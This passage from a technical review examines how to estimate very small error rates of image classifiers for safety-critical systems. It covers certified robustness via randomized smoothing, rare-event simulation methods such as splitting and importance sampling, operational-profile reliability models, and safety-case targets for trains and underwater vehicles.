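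They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimate that people would be right about 90% of the time as well, because roughly one attack in ten had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to participants.

A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would still have a measured error rate of about 10%, or 10,000 times the target. Wrong labels in an ordinary test set cause the same problem, but here the attack makes the labels wrong during the test by changing the images. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that researchers should redefine the attack to produce only images that still fit their labels. Their 90% limit is less certain than the labeling problem because it extrapolates from one training method far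 beyond the largest network they trained.

### What a certificate proves about one image

A mathematical proof can settle what a search leaves open. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image alters the classifier's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the verifier succeeds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. For the same images and the same limit, the true worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the two:

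certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides verifiers into exact and conservative ones. An exact verifier always determines whether a harmful change exists, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal units. A conservative verifier can handle larger networks but sometimes fails to certify a safe image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still uses a seven-layer network and small images, with a perturbation limit of 1/255 on the hardest of its three image sets.

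### Randomized smoothing step by step

Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier, without analysing the network's internals. To label an image, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of the noise.

The guarantee uses a different measure of distance from the per-pixel limit. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the base classifier gives the leading label to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the new classifier keeps that label under every change smaller than the radius

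R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹(p_A) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p_A of a bell curve lies. If p_A is 99% and σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so their old and new distributions largely overlap. The worst base classifier has a flat boundary between its labels, at right angles to the direction of the change. With that classifier, the leading label's share after a change of size d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a share. This stays above one half while d is less than R.

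A tester can't examine every noisy copy, so p_A has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies, count how many get that label, and calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A that has at most a 0.001 chance of being too high. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula to calculate the certified radius. Otherwise the procedure gives no answer.

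They tested this method on 500 ImageNet images. The table shows some of their results and the largest radius that each noise level allows with 100,000 copies.

| Radius | Noise level σ | Largest possible radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes objects harder to recognise, so accuracy falls even on images that nobody has perturbed. A radius of 1.0 is also small. It covers a change of about 8 levels out of 255 in 1,000 pixels, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Making all of them one level brighter is a change of size 1.5, which the certificates in the first two rows of the table don't cover.

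### The limit on the radius and the chance of a false certificate

The largest possible radius comes from the sample size. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the lower confidence bound on p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of a false certificate. The radius therefore can't exceed

R_max = σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 copies per image and α = 0.001, this limit is about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that never changes its answer. Raising it to 5σ would take about 24 million copies per image.

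An α of 0.001 is a hundred times the 10^-5 target, but a much stricter α only slightly reduces the largest radius that can be certified. Reducing α to 10^-5 lowers that limit from 3.8σ to 3.7σ. A developer who wanted 95% confidence that all 300,000 certificates in a large test were true could set α to 0.05 divided by 300,000, and the limit would still be 3.6σ. A false certificate is also less serious than a wrong label, since it means only that the stated radius is too large.

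The new classifier's routine predictions are random too. Using 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for each prediction, which is too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. When they limited the chance of returning a label other than the true majority label to 0.001, the classifier gave no answer for 12% of the images. Using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%, but each prediction takes much longer.

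### Images without a certificate

A certificate covers only one image and its close neighbours. Two photographs whose pixel values typically differ by 50 levels out of 255 are about 76 units apart, measured in the same way as the radii. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 for one therefore gives no information about the other, even if both show a pedestrian at the same crossing.

Certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample, like any other test score. If all 500 of Cohen and colleagues' images had received correct certificates, the 95% upper bound on the share of images without one would still have been 0.6%. To show that this share is at most 10^-5, a developer would again need about 300,000 representative images with no failures. A certificate gives stronger evidence about each image but doesn't reduce the number of images needed. At the 110 seconds Cohen and colleagues needed per ImageNet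 image, certifying 300,000 would take one processor a little over a year.

A developer with enough computing power could instead certify each image as it arrives during use. Certification doesn't require the correct label, so it can't detect misclassifications. If the classifier labels a pedestrian "empty road" and keeps that label under every small change to the image, the wrong label still receives a valid certificate.

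### Does the worst case matter for accidents?

Lohn argues that a system's vulnerability to attack is partly separate from whether it is safe to certify. He writes that snow "will not change the way it falls" to interfere with an algorithm. He adds that people don't call cars brittle even though anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one. On this view, a worst-case error rate of 25% does not predict how often accidents will happen.

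Bunzel's figures give this argument some practical support, because defending a classifier against attacks tends to make it worse on ordinary images. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 6.4% of clean images, against 0.5% for the best ordinary one. Even if the ordinary classifier failed on every attacked image, the robust one would make more errors overall unless attackers had altered at least 7% of the images. Some of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in network design, but Bunzel also finds that adversarial training lowers accuracy between networks of the same or similar design.

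The reply is that adversarial failures show that a high score on unaltered test images does not justify assuming that nearly identical images are safe. Cohen and colleagues note that, for a modern classifier, an attacker can usually find a change too small for a person to see that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Robustness to attacks is also related to robustness to everyday changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence made labels much more stable under slight shifts, tilts and similar changes, even though attackers had already found a way around it.

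Both arguments can be right about the same classifier. If its boundary were flat and random noise caused an error with probability 10^-5, the smallest change that causes an error would be 4.3σ. A typical noisy copy of a 224-by-224 colour image is 388σ away from the original, about 90 times as far. An attacker could therefore cause an error with a change far smaller than the noise, even though the noise itself would cause one only once in 100,000 tries.

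A worst-case error rate can't replace the error rate in operation for a system that faces only weather and sensor noise. If someone might tamper with the images, the developer needs both rates, because an attacker can present a harmful image every time, even if that image would rarely occur by chance.

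## Estimating very small failure probabilities by simulation

A tester can estimate how often camera noise, rather than an attacker, would change an image's label by adding random noise to the image many times and counting the changes. Plain counting takes too long if the label changes only once in 100 million copies, so researchers have borrowed methods from other fields that find rare events faster. These methods can produce estimates far below 10^-5, but each estimate applies to only one image and one kind of noise.

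### The local failure probability

The local failure probability is the probability that a classifier mislabels one given image after random changes from a stated distribution. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define it with a score and a noise distribution. The score compares the original label with its strongest rival:

s(x) = (highest category score among the other labels) − (category score of the original label).

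This is negative while the classifier keeps the original label and reaches zero when another label draws level. If p(x) is the probability density of the noisy version x, the local failure probability is

I = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where 1[s(x) ≥ 0] equals one if the label has changed and zero otherwise. The integral adds up the probability of every noisy version that changes the label. One minus I is the share of noisy copies that keep their label, which some researchers call probabilistic robustness.

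The tester chooses p(x). For images, Webb and colleagues used uniform noise, which moves each pixel value independently by up to ε in either direction. This covers the same images as the usual adversarial test, but treats them as equally likely instead of searching for the worst one. A certificate for the image would imply that the failure probability I is zero. When I isn't zero, its value still distinguishes an image that fails in one of a hundred noisy copies from one that fails in one of a billion.

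### What direct sampling costs

The simplest way to estimate I is to draw n noisy copies and count the label changes. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of I, is

√((1 − I)/(nI)).

For a relative error of 10%, n has to be about 100/I, which is 10^7 noisy copies when I is 10^-5. About 100 of them will change the label. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this number prohibitive even for a single image classifier. That is fair for a large test set but overstated for one image. Webb and colleagues ran five million noisy copies through a network with about two million parameters in roughly an hour, so ten million would take about two hours. On the same hardware, 10,000 test images would take more than two years.

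A safety claim needs only an upper limit on I, which takes fewer samples than a precise estimate. By the zero-failure rule, if the label doesn't change on any of 300,000 noisy copies, I is at most 10^-5 with 95% confidence. At the same pace, this test takes less than four minutes. The rule's assumptions are also easier to meet here than with real photographs, because software draws the noise independently for each copy and nobody has to label the copies. Direct sampling becomes impractical for much smaller probabilities. At I = 10^-10, an estimate with a relative error of 10% takes 10^12 copies, or about 23 years for one image.

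### Multi-level splitting, step by step

Multi-level splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. It relies on the score to tell which noisy copies are close to changing the label. If L₁, L₂ and so on are rising levels of the score, ending at zero, then

I = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the level before).

Five factors of 0.1 make 10^-5, and a few thousand copies are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 well. Engineers have used the same idea for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail, under the name subset simulation. In the version that Webb and colleagues adapted for neural networks, the tester proceeds as follows:

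1. Draw N noisy copies of the image, run the classifier on each, and compute the scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth of the copies reach, or at zero if that score is already above zero.
3. Discard the copies below the level and duplicate the survivors at random until there are N copies again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes its score below the level.
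5. Set the next level from the new scores and repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the surviving shares together.

Without step 4, the new set would be a few copies repeated many times. The small changes are Metropolis–Hastings moves, a standard way to sample from a distribution that can't be sampled directly. Here that distribution is the original noise, restricted to copies above the current level. If four levels each keep a tenth of the copies and 30% of the copies in the last round have changed label, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 × 10^-5.

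Wang and colleagues estimate that the method takes N runs of the classifier per level. With N = 20,000 and five levels, estimating a probability of 10^-5 takes 10^5 runs, a hundredth as many as direct sampling takes. The relative error would be about 5% if all the copies were independent, but it is larger in practice because duplicated copies still resemble one another after a few moves.

Splitting saves more when step 4 is short. In their first experiment, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 moves per copy, and each move needs its own run of the network, so one level takes 10^7 runs. Direct sampling needs the same number for the whole estimate at 10^-5, so splitting has no advantage there with these settings. At 10^-10, splitting takes 10^8 runs over ten levels, compared with 10^12 for direct sampling.

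If no noisy version changes the label, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen cut-off, and record the probability as zero. In one experiment the cut-off was e^-250, or about 10^-109. A recorded zero means that the estimate fell below the cut-off, which doesn't prove that the label can't change.

### How well splitting worked

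Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a problem with known answers. They used a small network with six inputs that predicted whether two cars would collide, and 500 formal properties that other researchers had written for it. The network was small enough for exact verification, which had shown that 172 of the properties could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting correctly identified whether each of the 500 could be violated. Direct sampling with 10^10 draws found no violation for eight of the 172.

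The eight misses matter less for a safety claim than for showing that violations exist, because direct sampling still supported a very low probability in each case. With no violation in 10^10 draws, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 3 × 10^-10, which may well be correct for all eight. Splitting also found examples of the rare violations, which a developer can inspect or use for training.

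The same researchers then studied image classifiers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. DenseNet is a deep network design used for real image tasks.

| Task | Network | Copies per level | Direct draws for comparison | Time with splitting | Time with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | Small, six inputs | 10,000 | 10^10 | About 3 seconds | About 3 minutes |
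| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 5 × 10^9 | A few minutes | About 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 2 million settings | 300 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 to 15 minutes | About an hour |

The two methods agreed closely wherever the noise was strong enough for direct sampling to find label changes. With weaker noise, splitting still gave estimates, but there was nothing to check them against. On MNIST, 250 moves per copy gave acceptable accuracy, but CIFAR-10 needed more because its images have about four times as many pixel values. The DenseNet run used only 300 copies because no more fitted in memory. Even if the copies were independent, the relative error at 10^-5 would be nearly 40%, which is good enough to estimate the order of magnitude but not to tell whether the probability is below a nearby limit.

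The settings can also bias the result. When Webb and colleagues kept a quarter or half of the copies at each level instead of a tenth, the estimates differed more from the direct ones, and the gap was larger for rarer events. A tester without a direct estimate to compare with would have to detect this bias by changing the settings and checking whether the estimate changes.

They also used splitting to track a network's failure probability during training. They trained an MNIST classifier in the ordinary way, then for another 100 passes through the data with a method that makes its classifications provably robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 test images, the classifier was already mostly robust to changes of 0.1 before this second stage began. The second stage lowered the local failure probability for changes of up to 0.2. For changes of up to 0.3, the probability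 began to rise again after about 20 passes, so training for robustness to small changes can eventually make a network less robust to larger ones.

### Importance sampling and the failures it can miss

In importance sampling, the tester draws noise from a substitute distribution that often changes the classifier's label. Each draw that changes the label gets a weight equal to its probability density under the real noise distribution divided by its density under the substitute, and every other draw gets a weight of zero. Over many draws, the average weight approaches the true probability of a label change.

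A one-dimensional example shows how much this can reduce the number of draws. Suppose the noise follows a standard normal distribution and the label changes whenever the noise is 4 or more, which happens with probability 3.2 × 10^-5. If the tester centres the draws on 4, half of them change the label, and 10,000 draws give the probability to within about 2%. Direct sampling would need about 70 million draws for the same accuracy.

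If the label also changes at −4 or below, the true probability doubles, but a draw centred on 4 lands below −4 only about six times in 10^16. The tester sees the same results as before, calculates the same narrow margin of error, and reports half the true value. If a draw did land there, it would have a weight of more than 10^10, compared with less than 0.0004 for a draw at 4 or above, and the estimate would be far too high. These rare overestimates make the method correct on average, even though a typical run underestimates the probability.

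In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), Bai, Huang and colleagues avoid this by searching for all the important failure regions before sampling. For Gaussian noise, they find the most probable noisy version of the image that changes the label, called a dominating point. They then exclude the half-space beyond it and search the remaining space for the next most probable one. An optimisation program can find these points exactly for networks made of piecewise-linear units, as many common ones are. Finally, they sample from a mixture of distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

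The search gets much harder as the input grows. In the 2020 paper, a small network that classified telescope data had 217 dominating points, even though each image had been reduced to ten numbers. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, ran the search on a single MNIST image with 784 pixels. Their network had about 95% accuracy and only two layers of 20 units, which is tiny by current standards. Finding the first 100 dominating points still took a week, and the researchers stopped there without knowing how many remained.

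They then estimated the local failure probability with between 1 and 41 of these points, at several noise levels. The number of points made no noticeable difference to the estimates. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10^7 draws wherever direct sampling found any label changes. Direct sampling found none at the weakest noise level, so the estimates at that level have no independent check.

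A second example in the 2021 paper has exactly ten dominating points, all known, so estimates that use one point can be compared with estimates that use all ten. Bai and colleagues estimated the probability that a random walk of ten steps rises above a fixed height. With the smallest steps, they got 9.2 × 10^-8 whether they used one point or all ten. With steps one and a half times as large, they got 3.1 × 10^-4 from one point and 3.2 × 10^-4 from all ten. Importance sampling can therefore give stable estimates of probabilities as small as about 10^-7 with only 10,000 draws, at least on a problem whose structure is understood.

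Bai and colleagues explain this with a theorem. As the noise shrinks, the nearest failure region accounts for almost all of the failure probability, so a sampler that ignores the other regions still gives a nearly correct estimate. The theorem requires the number of draws not to grow too fast, because a very long run would eventually hit a neglected region and receive an enormous weight. This condition is awkward for a safety assessment, where more testing ought to help. The theorem also describes a limit, so a tester with one fixed noise level can't use it to tell how much the neglected regions contribute. Bai and colleagues acknowledge a risk of underestimation and consider it safer to include every dominating point when that is feasible, which it very probably isn't for a photograph with 150,000 pixel values.

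### Learning the score from examples

Wang and colleagues developed SCARCE to avoid needing a hand-made score. They train a second network to turn each noisy image into a short list of numbers, so that images the classifier gets wrong lie apart from those it gets right. The score is a simple geometric measure of how close an image lies to the failures, and the rest of the procedure is ordinary subset simulation.

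They tested 13 such scores on MNIST, then used the best five in a comparison on 100 new images. The reference values came from a million direct draws per image.

| Method | Mean estimate | Mean absolute error | False positives | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 4.03 × 10^-3 | – | – | 1,000,000 |
| SCARCE, five scores | 4.02 to 4.03 × 10^-3 | 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^-5 | 20 to 37 | 661,000 to 715,000 |
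| Standard subset simulation | 9.64 × 10^-3 | 5.7 × 10^-3 | 70 | 447,000 |

SCARCE was far more accurate than standard subset simulation, which overestimated the mean failure probability by a factor of 2.4. But that mean is about 4 × 10^-3, which is 400 times 10^-5, so this is hardly a test of rare events. At that probability, direct sampling reaches a relative error of 10% with about 25,000 draws, while SCARCE used more than 25 times as many. SCARCE's mean absolute error is also slightly larger than 10^-5. That is excellent when the failure probability is 4 × 10^-3, but if the probability were 10^-5, the error would be larger than the probability itself.

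The false positives appear to be images for which a method found label changes and direct sampling found none. If so, at least 70 of the 100 images had no label change in a million draws, and the mean comes entirely from the other 30 or fewer, whose average must be more than 1%. Some of the false positives may be correct, because a million draws without a label change only show that the probability is below about 3 × 10^-6, not that it is zero.

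The comparison is also weak evidence against splitting in general. Wang and colleagues blame the overestimate on a badly set threshold, and they took the settings from an earlier tool for testing explanations of a network's output. The score that Webb and colleagues used avoids this problem because the label changes exactly when the score reaches zero, and an image classifier provides that score with no extra work.

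Learning a score also requires examples of failures. A million noisy copies of an image contain about ten failures if the probability is 10^-5, and most likely none if it is 10^-8. A developer could collect failures under stronger noise instead, but would then have to show that the score still works under the weaker noise. Wang and colleagues' results from applying the method to language models give some reason for caution about such transfers. One of the five scores that performed best on MNIST had an average error of 57% on language models. A different score worked well, but its correction factor, fitted on one type of attack, gave an estimate 42% too low on another type.

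### A guarantee against overestimates only

SCARCE comes with a mathematical guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

estimate ≤ true probability / δ.

With δ = 0.05, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, so the true probability is at least one twentieth of the estimate. If the estimate is 10^-6, the true probability is at least 5 × 10^-8, but a true probability of 10^-2 would also satisfy the guarantee.

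A safety claim needs an upper limit on the true probability, but the SCARCE guarantee only limits overestimation, so a procedure that always answered zero would satisfy it. An appendix to the paper calls the reported probability a statistically valid upper bound, although this does not follow from the theorem. The proof also assumes that the estimate at each level is not too high on average. Wang and colleagues say that theory does not guarantee this for a finite number of copies, though they consider their experiments consistent with it. They also regard the factor of 20 as too loose to serve as a quantitative bound.

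All of these methods are more likely to underestimate the failure probability than to overestimate it. Splitting moves copies in small steps, so if the early survivors gather near one failure region, they may never reach another. Importance sampling misses any failure region that the search has not found. With either method, repeated runs can give similar estimates that are all wrong.

Direct sampling does not have this problem, because it draws from the actual noise distribution. A tester can therefore use splitting to look for failures and direct sampling to support the claim that the failure probability is below the target. For a target of 10^-5, this takes the 300,000 copies already mentioned. For 10^-8, it takes 300 million copies without a label change, or about 60 hours per image at the speed of the DenseNet experiment.

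### What a figure of 10^-8 means

Suppose a simulation gives an accurate local failure probability of 10^-8 for a photograph of a pedestrian. That figure depends first on the label assigned to the original photograph. Webb and colleagues compare the classifier's label for each noisy copy with its label for the original image. A wrong label that never changes therefore gets a local failure probability of zero, just as it can get a valid certificate. Bai and colleagues avoid this by choosing an image that the network labels correctly, but the network mislabels about one test image in twenty, and the calculation excludes those images.

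The estimated failure probability is also very sensitive to the noise level. If the boundary between two labels is flat and Gaussian noise crosses it with probability 10^-8, the boundary lies 5.6 standard deviations away. Noise that is 10% stronger crosses it with probability 1.7 × 10^-7, or 17 times as often, and noise that is 50% stronger crosses it with probability 9 × 10^-5. Few developers could state a camera's noise to within 10% across all temperatures and light levels and over the life of the sensor.

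Real degradations may not resemble the noise model. The image experiments described here changed every pixel independently, but a raindrop or motion blur changes groups of neighbouring pixels together. If one image in a million has a raindrop in the wrong place and the classifier mislabels half of those images, raindrops alone cause errors at a rate of 5 × 10^-7, 50 times the simulated figure. The methods accept any noise that software can generate, so a tester could also simulate raindrops, but the estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated raindrops are and how often real ones occur.

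Finally, the estimated failure probability applies to only one photograph. The average over many photographs depends mostly on the worst of them, as it did in the SCARCE experiment. For the average to be 10^-5, at most one image in 50,000 can fail half the time, even if all the others never fail. As with certificates, the number of photographs tested limits what can be claimed about all images. If a tester finds a tiny local failure probability for all of 100 randomly chosen images, up to 3% of all images could still be fragile.

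## Reliability models that combine tests with expected use

To turn the local failure probabilities of many photographs into one error rate in use, an assessor must also know how often each kind of image occurs. Software engineers call the probability distribution of a system's inputs in use its operational profile. Several researchers have proposed ways to combine this profile with test results.

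### Adding up the cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, divide the space of possible inputs into small regions called cells. For each cell, they estimate the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input from it and the share of inputs in use that fall into it. They multiply the two numbers for each cell and add the results to get the error rate in use. Lohn's sum over weather conditions has the same form, but these cells are much smaller.

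| Cell | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 10^-6 | 9.0 × 10^-7 |
| Less common | 0.099 | 10^-5 | 9.9 × 10^-7 |
| Rare | 0.001 | 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| All | 1 | – | 1.2 × 10^-5 |

Only one image in 1,000 falls into the rare cell, but that cell accounts for 84% of the errors. Whether the classifier meets a target of 10^-5 therefore depends on the cell's share of images. The total error rate would be 6.9 × 10^-6 if that share were 0.0005, meeting the target, but 2.2 × 10^-5 if it were 0.002, missing the target.

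Splitting the inputs this way lets a developer concentrate testing on the rare cell, where about 10,000 labelled images are enough to measure a failure probability of 10^-2 to within 10%. A random sample would need ten million images to include that many from that cell. The developer can also recalculate the error rate for a new place without new tests. If the rare cell made up 1% of use there, the error rate would be about 10^-4.

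The common cell needs a larger test because it makes up 90% of use. Its failure probability can't exceed 1.1 × 10^-5 even if the other cells never fail, and a zero-failure test at that level takes about 270,000 images. The model therefore saves much labelling only if the developer can test cells without new labelled photographs, as Zhao and colleagues do with noisy copies of existing ones.

### How a cell gets its size, label and share

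Noisy copies also need correct labels. Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier observation that pictures with different true labels are at least a distance 2r apart in pixel values, where r is three to seven times the size of the changes in a typical adversarial test. They therefore assume that all pictures in a cell smaller than r have the same true label, so the label of one photograph can be used for every noisy copy in its cell.

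The distance r has to be estimated from the images collected so far, and the smallest distance found between images with different labels can shrink but not grow as more images are added. On ImageNet it would be zero, because Vasudevan and colleagues found validation images that also appear in the training set under different labels.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem set by Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier assigns one of two labels to points in a unit square. They divide the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004, because the closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. A cell that contains labelled points takes their label. If it contains points with both labels, they set its failure probability to 1. If it contains no labelled points, they run the classifier on random points in the cell and treat the classifier's most common answer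 as the correct label.

The rule for empty cells can hide errors, because it gives a failure probability of zero even when the classifier is wrong everywhere in the cell. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. They call this a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label regions where it might not hold.

To estimate the shares, they use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every collected point and adds the curves together. A cell's share is the height of this sum at the cell's centre multiplied by the cell's area. The bell curves have a width of 0.2, or 50 times the side of a cell, so a cell's share depends mostly on points well outside it. A small region that the system visits unusually often would hardly show up in the estimate.

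Real images have far too many cells for this. Even with only two ranges for each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST image, there would be about 10^236 cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds a similar image from them. They use eight numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, divide this smaller space into cells, and estimate the profile there. They then test only the cells with the largest shares, adding the noise to full images.

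Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, for example, 99% of use, then assigning the untested cells either a failure probability of 1, the worst case, or the average of the tested cells. With the worst-case value, the estimated error rate is at least 0.01, a thousand times the target. Using the average means assuming that rare inputs are no harder than common ones. In the three-cell example, a developer who tested the first two cells and used their average for the third would report 1.9 × 10^-6, about a sixth of the true rate.

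### Results of the case studies

The table shows the results for the Siemens points, two other artificial sets of points, and two image sets. The times are how long one computer would take to test the cells one after another.

| Data | Error rate on test set | Cells tested | Estimated error rate in use | 97.5% upper bound | Computing time | Powers of ten above 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
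| Siemens points | 1.80% | 62,500 | 0.489% | 0.490% | 42 minutes | 2.7 |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 62,500 | 0.829% | 0.832% | 31 minutes | 2.9 |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 250,000 | 0.525% | 0.525% | 2.8 hours | 2.7 |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 170,000 | 3.65% | – | 20 hours | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23,000 | 23.4% | – | 43 hours | 4.4 |

None of the estimates is within a factor of 400 of the target. This is weak evidence about the best classifiers, because this MNIST network makes 26 times as many errors on the test set as the record ensemble. The results are more useful as a check on the method.

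For all three sets of points, the upper bound is lower than the error rate on the test set, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. The model assumes that the collected data are a random sample of real use. If the test points are also such a sample, their error rate directly estimates the error rate in use, and the bounds are probably too low. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of these networks. The rule for empty cells is another possible cause, and the gap is smallest for the dense points, where fewer regions lack labelled data.

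The bounds are also suspiciously close to the estimates. The stated formula for the bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance, but the published bounds match this only if the figures listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens points should be 0.88%. The formula also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their shares from nearly the same bell curves, so an error in one cell's share is likely to recur in its neighbour's.

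On the image sets, the estimated error rates are higher than the test error rates because they also cover noisy copies of the images. The size of the noise is based on the distance between labels, and a real camera may produce much less, so the 23.4% estimate for CIFAR-10 is not a forecast of the classifier's error rate in operation. Zhao and colleagues hope that their model can supply the prior confidence that Bayesian methods need, but estimates this high can't justify confidence in a rate of 10^-6.

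Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the model. They pick k of the collected images at random instead of testing the most common cells, estimate the failure probability around each image, and take an average weighted by the profile. The resulting confidence bound for image data covers only the uncertainty from testing k images, because they treat errors in the profile and in the local failure probabilities as negligible. On MNIST, the weights were so uneven that the variance fluctuated as k grew and the bound stayed loose.

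The weighting appears to count common images twice. If the collected images are a random sample of real use, common kinds already appear more often among the k images, and the weights favour them again. If the three cells above are equal in size, this would turn an error rate of 1.2 × 10^-5 into 1.1 × 10^-6, so a classifier that misses the target would appear to meet it easily. With a random sample, the unweighted average that Dong and colleagues report for comparison would be the better estimate. On MNIST, the weighted estimate was much lower than the unweighted one.

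Dong and colleagues also tried the model on two robots: a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated error rate. On the wheeled robot, it reduced mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.99 to 0.80, and the researchers warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

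### From a system requirement to a classifier target

An estimated error rate needs a target for comparison. Dong and colleagues derive the target as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The top claim is that the whole system is acceptably safe. They restate this as the claim that the system meets a list of safety requirements, then divide the numerical requirements among its components.

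Their example is the underwater vehicle, which inspects equipment such as pipelines and must keep a safe distance from it. A team of experts examines the data passing between the vehicle's components and asks what would happen if a value were wrong, late or missing. If object detection passes a wrong label to path planning, for instance, the vehicle may steer too close and hit the pipeline. The team then draws a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of component failures lead to the accident.

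The classifier's target depends heavily on the shape of the tree. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance in at most one approach in ten million. If this happens only when the classifier mislabels the pipeline and the sonar also fails, and the sonar fails independently in one approach in 100, the classifier can fail in up to one approach in 100,000. If either failure alone is enough, the classifier must fail in fewer than one approach in ten million.

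The fault tree can't produce a number for the classifier without a limit for the whole system, which has to come from outside the tree. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators use, such as a French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they recommend a comparison with human divers and remote operators, but they acknowledge that records of human performance may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. Their detailed argument covers only classification, so the vehicle's ability to locate objects, detect them in time and track them would need separate measures.

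### Input classes from inside the network

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) sort all possible images into classes according to how a trained convolutional network transforms them from layer to layer. They then use a statistical test to estimate the residual probability of a classification error, with an upper confidence limit. Their example is a camera system that detects obstacles in front of freight trains with no staff on board. They argue that a tester has to consider the network's internal structure to show that the test images have covered its units and the connections between layers.

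If the test images are a random sample of real use, the basic bound doesn't require this coverage, because the zero-failure rule already allows for classes that no test image belongs to. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) states that the classes do give stronger estimates of the number of test images needed. An empty class could also indicate that the test set is incomplete. But if a network processes a person in dark clothing the same way as an empty track, both images may belong to the same class, and pictures of empty track would then be enough to cover it.

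Wiesbrock, of the German company ITPower Solutions, objects that the method depends on the training data and assumes the training and validation images are complete and representative. The test therefore can't detect bias in those images, and the confidence limit holds only if they are unbiased. He also doubts that this way of forming classes would work for more complex recognition systems.

Peleska and colleagues use machine learning only to detect obstacles, which leaves less to prove about the network in the safety case. The rest of the train's control system is conventional, so existing railway standards can cover it. For the learned part they use ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous systems. They limit the train to 120 km/h because they know of no reliable published failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. Their hazard rate for the train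 depends on several redundant channels, so it is not the error rate of a single network.

### Probabilistic models of the operating domain

Wiesbrock's own proposal starts by describing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system has to work. Engineers often describe these conditions with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. He adds probabilities to the ontology so that it also describes how often each combination of properties occurs.

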